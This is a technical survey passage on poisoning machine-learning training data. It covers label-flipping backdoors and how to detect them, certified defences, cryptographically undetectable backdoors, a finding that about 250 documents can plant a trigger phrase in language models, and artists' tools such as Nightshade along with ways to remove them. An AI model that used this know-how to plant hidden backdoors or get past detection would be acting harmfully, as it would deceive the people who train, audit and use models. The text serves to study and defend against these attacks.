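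Poisoned data is harder to find when the network used to search for it has learned from it. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studies FLIP, an attack that changes only labels. The attacker chooses the new labels so that training on ordinary images changes the network's weights in much the same way as training on triggered images would. Changing 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 made a network misclassify 99.7% of triggered images from one class as the attacker's chosen class.

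To find the changed labels, Dey and Islam compared each image's label with those of its nearest neighbours. When the attack targeted dogs and cats, this check had an AUC of 55% in the poisoned network's feature space, barely better than guessing. In the feature space of DINOv2, a public network trained without these labels, its AUC was 97%. A related check compared images with class averages in that space. It stopped an attack on trucks after deleting 6% of the data. SPECTRE, a stronger variant of spectral signatures, also stopped the attack but deleted 20% of every class. On three harder pairs of classes, about a quarter of the attack survived the class-average check, and an attacker who knew about the check could evade it.

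A good detection score did not guarantee a safe network either. On dogs and cats, a method called Confident Learning ranked the changed labels better than the class-average check did, but after retraining, the attack succeeded 2.6 times as often as it did with that check.

A defender can also try to erase a backdoor without finding the poison, by training the network further on clean images. Wang and colleagues report that this often reduces the success of otherwise effective attacks almost to zero. They argue that clean images correct the network only in the parts of feature space where clean images lie. Their own attack, DSA, therefore uses a different small perturbation for each triggered image to move it into a part where clean images are scarce, and it only requires poisoning the data. After further training on clean images, DSA's success rate was 50 to 85 percentage points higher than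 that of the strongest earlier attacks they tested.

### Certified defences

Certified defences guarantee a prediction against every attack within stated limits, without trying to identify the poisoned data. The usual approach trains many networks on random samples of the data and takes a vote among them. Suppose each network trains on 100 randomly drawn images, and the attacker has altered 0.1% of the dataset. About 9.5% of the networks will receive at least one altered image. If 90% of the networks vote for "7", the attacker can change at most about 9.5% of the votes, so "7" still wins.

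This simple argument doesn't cover a trigger in the test image, which could fool even a network trained without poisoned data. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, therefore also add random noise to the training and test images. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's changes, altered and unaltered images have similar distributions once it is added, which limits how much the vote can change.

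The guarantee holds only if the defender does the training and the attacker stays within limits on the number of altered images and the size of each change. In the backdoor tests on MNIST, the labels stayed correct and no change could exceed an L2 length of 1. With pixel values from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white reaches this limit. Turning four white produces a change with an L2 length of 2, so even a patch that small falls outside the guarantee.

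Rose and Oprea could guarantee correct answers for more than 45% of test images on the task of telling 1 from 7, with 2% of the training data poisoned. An earlier method, RAB, could guarantee none once more than 0.5% of the data was poisoned. But a 45% guarantee is weak for a two-class task, because a classifier that always answered "1" would be right about half the time whatever the attacker did. The MNIST tests also required 10,000 networks.

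### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that someone who trains a model for a customer can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of testing will reveal. Their proof relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker builds a signature check into the model. The model treats part of its input as a message and another part as the signature, and gives the attacker's chosen answer only if the signature is valid.

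A common kind of digital signature is 512 bits long. An attacker could store one in a CIFAR-10 image by overwriting the lowest bit of 512 of its 3,072 values, which changes each by at most one brightness step. To trigger the backdoor, a tester without the key would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers assume is infeasible. Seeing earlier triggered images would not help the tester make a new one.

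That proof covers a tester who can only submit inputs and see the answers. Someone who examines the weights might find the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone with full access to the weights and training data, but only for simpler models, such as those that learn from randomly chosen features. This result assumes that a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors is hard to solve. Both proofs are compatible with certified defences, which assume that the defender does the training. They also leave open the possibility of removing a backdoor without detecting it. Deleting the lowest bit of every pixel value would destroy the signature in the CIFAR-10 example, though an attacker who expected this could store it elsewhere.

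### Readable triggers in language models

In text, a readable trigger can escape notice because there is so much training data. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents with a short code phrase followed by gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make every model produce gibberish after the phrase, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. This fits the formula from Wang and colleagues, in which a trigger that never occurs in clean data can work at any poisoned share if the model is trained on enough examples to learn it. A person who read one of the documents would probably find it strange,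 but nobody can read the roughly 200 billion words that the largest model trained on. It is less clear whether 250 documents would also be enough for much larger models or for behaviour more harmful than producing gibberish.

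## Data made useless for training: unlearnable examples and artists' tools

An availability attack, unlike a backdoor or a targeted poison, makes a model fail on everything. It usually requires changing nearly all of the training data, so the attacker is often the data's owner, such as a social media company that wants to show its users' photographs without letting others train on them. The photographs still have to look normal, so most researchers limit the change in each pixel value to 8/255 of the full range.

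### Noise that lowers the error

An exact attack would require solving the two-level problem described earlier, in which every change to the poison also changes the trained network. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, replaced it with an easier one:

min over θ of the average of [ min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

This is the formula for adversarial training with the inner maximum turned into a minimum. The weights and the noise now both lower the same loss, so Huang and colleagues call the result error-minimising noise. For CIFAR-10, they made it as follows:

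1. Train a surrogate network on the perturbed images for ten batches.
2. Run PGD downhill, changing each image in 20 small steps so that the loss for its correct label falls.
3. Repeat both steps until the network misclassifies fewer than 1% of the perturbed images.

A network learns only from its errors, so noise that makes the right answer easier leaves it less to learn from a picture. In the example near the beginning, a classifier gave the correct class, cat, a probability of 0.13. The loss was 2.04 and its slope with respect to the cat score was −0.87. If noise raises the probability to 0.99, the loss falls to 0.01 and the slope shrinks to −0.01, so training on that picture hardly changes the weights.

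An untrained network does not respond to the noise, but it can learn the noise faster than what cats look like. After that, the loss is low on every training image, so further training teaches the network little about ears and fur. Clean test images do not contain the noise, so the network does badly on them.

The arithmetic behind the panda example shows why such faint noise can be easy to learn. Suppose every dog in CIFAR-10 carries the same random pattern of +8 and −8 across its 3,072 values. If a sum weights each value by the sign of the pattern at that point, the pattern adds 8 × 3,072 = 24,576. Most of the photograph's own contributions cancel. If its values typically lie 60 steps from the average, they add up to about 60 × √3,072, or 3,300, so the pattern contributes about seven times as much as the photograph.

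Huang and colleagues tried both separate noise for each image and a single pattern shared by all images in a class. The table gives the percentage of clean test images that ResNet18 networks classified correctly. SVHN is a dataset of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Trained on clean data | Separate noise for each image | One pattern per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 96 | 8 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95 | 20 | 16 |
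| CIFAR-100 | 71 | 15 | 4 |

Guessing would score about 10% on the first two and 1% on CIFAR-100. Three other network designs, trained on the CIFAR-10 images with separate noise, scored between 19% and 29%, so the owner doesn't need to know which network someone else will train.

### When some of the data is clean

The effect almost disappears if the trainer also has clean images. The next table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy when Huang and colleagues added noise to only some of the images, with separate noise for each altered image.

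| Share altered | Trained on the clean images only | Trained on all images |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.75 | 94.38 |
| 40% | 92.56 | 93.10 |
| 60% | 89.77 | 91.90 |
| 80% | 84.30 | 86.85 |
| 100% | – | 19.93 |

Adding the altered images to the clean ones improves the network by only 0.5 to 2.6 points, and it doesn't spoil what the network learns from the clean ones. This nearly achieves the goal of an owner who wants to withhold data, but it wouldn't help an attacker who wanted to ruin someone else's model.

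One person can still benefit if the noise covers all of that person's pictures. Huang and colleagues altered the photographs of 50 people in a face dataset of 10,575. A recognition network trained on the whole set identified clean photographs of those 50 people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. The noise was much less effective at preventing the network from judging whether two photographs showed the same person, because the network had learned how to compare faces in general from the other 10,525 people.

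### Noise that raises the error, and a formula for training

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, changed the pixels to raise the loss of an ordinary trained network rather than lower it. They ran 250 steps of PGD and kept the correct labels. A picture of a dog might then contain faint patterns that the network associates with cats, but its label is still "dog". A new network trained on such pictures learns to associate cat patterns with the label "dog", so it classifies real cats as dogs.

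This is the reverse of the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who labelled such a picture "cat" and found that their network learned something true about cats. When Fowl and colleagues also switched to the labels that the original network assigned, accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. The 6.25% is below the 10% expected from guessing, which makes sense if the network had learned real patterns but matched them to the wrong labels.

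Huang and colleagues had reported that error-maximising noise fails when each image has its own noise pattern. They used 20 steps of PGD, whereas Fowl and colleagues used 250 and also varied the images while computing the noise. These differences may explain part of the disagreement.

Neural tangent generalization attacks (NTGA), which Yuan and Wu introduced in 2021, stay closer to the original two-level problem. They use a formula that predicts how training changes the outputs of an extremely wide network. It depends on the neural tangent kernel:

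K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = average over random starting weights of ∇f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xⱼ)

Here f is the network's output, and its slopes are taken with respect to the weights. The kernel measures how much a training step on one image affects the output for another. Suppose the slopes are (1, 2) for one image and (3, 1) for the other, so K is 5. If the first output is 0.4 too low, a step of size 0.1 on half the squared error raises the second output by 0.1 × 0.4 × 5 = 0.2. The attacker can use this formula to estimate how noise in the training images will affect predictions on other images, without training a network each time. The calculation is still slow. Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite a comparison in which NTGA took 5.2 hours and error-maximising noise took about half an hour.

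Later studies that repeated these attacks on CIFAR-10 include *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) and *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026). The table gives the percentage accuracy on clean test images, where lower accuracy means stronger protection.

| Study and network | Error-minimising | Error-maximising | NTGA |
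|---|---|---|---|
| Fowl and colleagues, ResNet18 | 20 | 6 | – |
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, ResNet18 | 25 | 8 | 41 |
| Zhu and colleagues, ResNet18 | 24 | 11 | 23 |
| Hapuarachchi and Xiong, pretrained ResNet50 | 31 | 77 | 55 |

Error-maximising noise is the strongest of the three in every test on ResNet18 and the weakest on the pretrained network. This may be because mislabelled patterns don't easily displace the useful features a pretrained network already has. Hapuarachchi and Xiong caution that such rankings depend heavily on the dataset and network. An owner can't control either, and many developers start from pretrained networks.

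### Evidence that the noise is a shortcut

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the labels in the training data but not in real use. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for one by giving a linear classifier only the perturbations, each with its image's label. The classifier fitted 100% of the error-minimising and NTGA perturbations and at least 91.5% of the error-maximising ones, but only 49.9% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures. The perturbations were almost linearly separable, meaning that weighted sums of their values could tell the classes apart almost completely.

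They then tested whether separability alone was enough to make data useless for training. For each class, they drew random points around a different corner of a high-dimensional cube and turned the points into faint image patterns. These made-up perturbations worked about as well as the calculated ones. Producing them for ImageNet took seconds, while earlier attacks needed dozens of hours.

A linear shortcut can be sufficient, but it isn't necessary. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues give the counterexample of autoregressive noise, in which each value follows from its neighbours by a rule that differs between classes. A linear classifier fitted only 39.58% of these perturbations, a smaller share than it fitted of the clean images, yet a ResNet18 trained on the altered images reached just 13.77% accuracy. A small convolutional network can separate this noise by class, so "simple" may describe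 effective noise better than "linear".

Zhu and colleagues also report that linear classifiers trained on unlearnable CIFAR-10 images still score over 30% on clean images, while deep networks can fall to 10%. If linear separability were the whole explanation, we would expect linear classifiers to be harmed at least as much.

Their own explanation uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. They measured it between a network's representations of clean images and its representations of the altered versions. Attacks that reduced it more also tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.78. That could simply be because a badly trained network represents everything badly, so a better test is to change the mutual information deliberately. When they added a penalty on mutual information to error-minimising noise, accuracy fell further, from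 24.17% to 15.62%. They also designed a new attack, MI-UE, which makes a network's representations of all images in a class nearly the same and cut accuracy to 9.95%.

In tests of several attacks, *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) reports that the weight gradients from altered images were nearly perpendicular to those from clean images, so a training step on the altered images does little to improve the model's performance on clean ones. Gradient matching, the attack from *Witches' Brew*, instead depends on making two gradients point in nearly the same direction.

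Networks learn something useful from supposedly unlearnable images. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues kept the inner layers of networks trained on such images and retrained only the last layer, using 5,000 clean pictures. Accuracy reached 70% for error-maximising noise and 57% for NTGA, compared with 36% for a network with random inner layers. Error-minimising noise protected the images better, limiting accuracy to 40%. This is a poor way to exploit the data, because Fowl and colleagues reached 82% by training a whole network on 5,000 clean pictures alone. But the results are evidence against the claim that the noise keeps private information out of the network.

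### Countermeasures

Adversarial training can counter this noise because the original image lies within the noise budget of the altered one. If a network gives the same correct answer for every image within 8/255 of the altered image, it also gives that answer for the original. Fowl and colleagues used this method to restore a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 83%, but they note that adversarial training can cut a ResNet50's accuracy on clean ImageNet from 76% to 48%.

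*Robust Unlearnable Examples* adds the trainer's expected reply to the calculation. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) describes noise δ that keeps the loss low even after adversarial training has added its own worst perturbation ρ:

min over θ, min over δ, max over ρ of L(x + δ + ρ, y; θ)

Projection targets linear shortcuts. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues train a linear classifier on the altered images, then subtract from each image the part that lies along the classifier's weights. If an image is (5, 2) and the weights point along (0.6, 0.8), the part to subtract has length 5 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6, which leaves (2.24, −1.68). The weighted sum is now zero, so the shortcut is gone. On CIFAR-10, projection removes only 10 of the 3,072 dimensions. It raised accuracy from 14% to 90% when each class had one error-minimising pattern, and from 25% to 65% when each image had its own.

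The table shows Zhu and colleagues' results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent. ISS uses simple image compression such as JPEG. AVATAR purifies the images with an image generator, as in the tests of M-Attack-V2.

| Noise | No countermeasure | Adversarial training, 4/255 | Adversarial training, 8/255 | ISS | AVATAR | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 90 | 85 | 83 | 89 | 89 |
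| Error-minimising | 24 | 84 | 85 | 83 | 87 | 72 |
| Error-maximising | 11 | 88 | 83 | – | – | – |
| NTGA | 23 | 88 | 84 | 81 | 85 | 78 |
| Autoregressive | 17 | 90 | 85 | 83 | 88 | 85 |
| Robust error-minimising | 23 | 39 | 86 | 83 | 86 | 30 |
| MI-UE | 10 | 32 | 71 | 81 | 86 | 19 |

Robust noise still works against adversarial training with half the noise's own perturbation budget, but not with the full budget. MI-UE withstands projection and does better than the others against strong adversarial training. Neither robust noise nor MI-UE withstands compression or AVATAR. The result for autoregressive noise under projection is doubtful, since Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured 13% and Zhu and colleagues report 85%. The two teams may have used different versions of the noise.

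One-pixel shortcut is unusual because it changes the same pixel in every image of a class, with no limit on the size of the change. Adversarial training left accuracy at 12%, because it allows only limited changes to each pixel, but projection raised accuracy to 88%. When the shortcut was combined with error-minimising noise, accuracy was 12% with adversarial training and 39% with projection.

Common training augmentations are much less effective. Cutout, which blanks out part of each picture, left Huang and colleagues' network at 19% accuracy. Mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels, reached 59% against separate noise for each image but only 18% against one pattern per class. Hapuarachchi and Xiong report that converting images to greyscale can defeat error-minimising noise. They also cite studies in which all three main kinds of noise failed against contrastive learning.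 This method trains networks to recognise different views of the same picture without using labels, so a shortcut to the label is of little use.

An owner can't alter copies of a picture that others already have, but a trainer can try countermeasures until one works. The trainer may also be able to detect that the images have been altered. Hapuarachchi and Xiong fitted a linear classifier to whole images, without access to the originals. Its accuracy was 48% on clean CIFAR-10 and over 99% on images with error-minimising noise or NTGA, but only 49% on images with autoregressive noise.

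### Glaze and Nightshade

Image generators learn from captioned pictures, and someone can make a public generator imitate one artist by training it further on a small collection of that artist's work. *Glaze* (2023) introduced a tool that artists can use to add a perturbation, or "cloak", to their pictures before posting them.

Glaze first makes a copy of the picture in a clearly different style. It then looks for a small perturbation that gives the original similar features to the copy:

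minimise ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(copy)‖² + α · max(LPIPS − p, 0)

Here Φ gives the features of a picture, and the second term is a penalty that applies only when the LPIPS distance from the original exceeds a limit p. The method resembles the feature collision in Poison Frogs, but it targets style instead of class. A generator trained on the cloaked pictures should associate the artist's name with the wrong style. In the makers' tests, which relied on ratings from more than 1,000 artists, Glaze disrupted mimicry over 92% of the time, and over 85% when the mimic tried countermeasures.

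Nightshade, from the same group at the University of Chicago, is meant to damage the generator. A poisoned picture still looks like a dog and has a caption about a dog, but its features resemble those of a cat. After training on enough of these, the generator draws cats when someone asks for dogs. Unlike the unlearnable examples above, Nightshade can work without altering most of the training data, because only a small share of the captions in a large collection mention any one subject. Its makers reported that fewer than 100 poisoned pictures could corrupt the response of Stable Diffusion XL, a public generator, to a chosen prompt.

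### LightShed and other removal methods

Anyone can download these tools, so an attacker can run one on clean pictures to get as many pairs of clean and protected versions as needed. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) uses such pairs to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then builds an output from the compressed version, to produce only the perturbation.

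According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), LightShed next measures the entropy of the reconstructed perturbation, or how varied its values are. The entropy is 0 bits if the reconstruction is blank and 2 bits if its values are spread equally over four levels. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, LightShed treats the picture as protected and subtracts the reconstruction. For example, if the protection tool raised a pixel from 100 to 108 and the autoencoder estimates the change as 7, the cleaned value is 101.

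According to the University of Cambridge, LightShed detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy. If protected pictures are rare, most of its alarms could still be false. But a false alarm does a scraper little harm, because subtracting the faint perturbation LightShed reconstructs hardly changes a clean picture.

LightShed needs examples from a known protection tool, so a new tool could evade it for a time. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* treats LightShed's success as a sign that current protections are too regular, and suggests making them more varied. This would not help pictures already online with an older cloak, and it would be less effective against attacks that need no examples. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) shows that ordinary image-to-image models such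 as FLUX can remove protections without training on pairs of clean and protected pictures.

In 2023, a method called IMPRESS appeared to remove Glaze's protection and restore mimicry. Glaze's makers disputed this in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), where they ran the IMPRESS code and reported several limitations. Their objections do not address LightShed, which works differently.

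### Protection or sabotage

*Nightshade* (2023) presents poisoning as a way to encourage companies and owners to negotiate licences for training data. Even temporary protection can serve this purpose if it makes unlicensed pictures more trouble to use than licensed ones, and a company that must detect and clean millions of pictures does face an extra cost. The 2026 results weaken this argument, since a general-purpose image model is much easier to obtain than a specialised removal tool.

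The LightShed team worries more about artists who rely on the tools. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) describes a "false sense of protection". An artist who would otherwise have kept a picture offline may post it because it is cloaked, and can't take it back. Publishing a removal method could also help scrapers, and the team shares its code only on request and for research.

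Whether such poisoning counts as sabotage depends partly on the kind. Unlearnable examples do little harm to a trainer who also has clean data. When Fowl and colleagues mixed 20% altered images with 80% clean ones, accuracy was 93.65%, against 93.90% with the clean images alone. Nightshade is designed to do harm, and a corrupted generator would also produce worse images for users who had no part in collecting the pictures. Its defenders can reply that the artist altered only their own work, and that a company can avoid the damage by asking permission.

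That reply is weaker when the trainer did have permission. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025), in *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that an authorised user may train on poisoned data without knowing it. They propose that owners add a faint watermark, which approved users can detect by using a secret key to compute a weighted sum of the pixel values. The owner can also give those users a way to remove the poison. To be reliable, the watermark must cover enough of the image to stand out from the image's own contribution to the sum. By their formula, if a third party adds a watermark of strength 8/255 to a 224-by-224 colour image after poisoning, it must cover about a quarter of the values to guarantee that a watermarked image has a higher sum than a clean one 98% of the time. CIFAR-10 images are too small for that guarantee at the same strength, even if the watermark covers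 every value.
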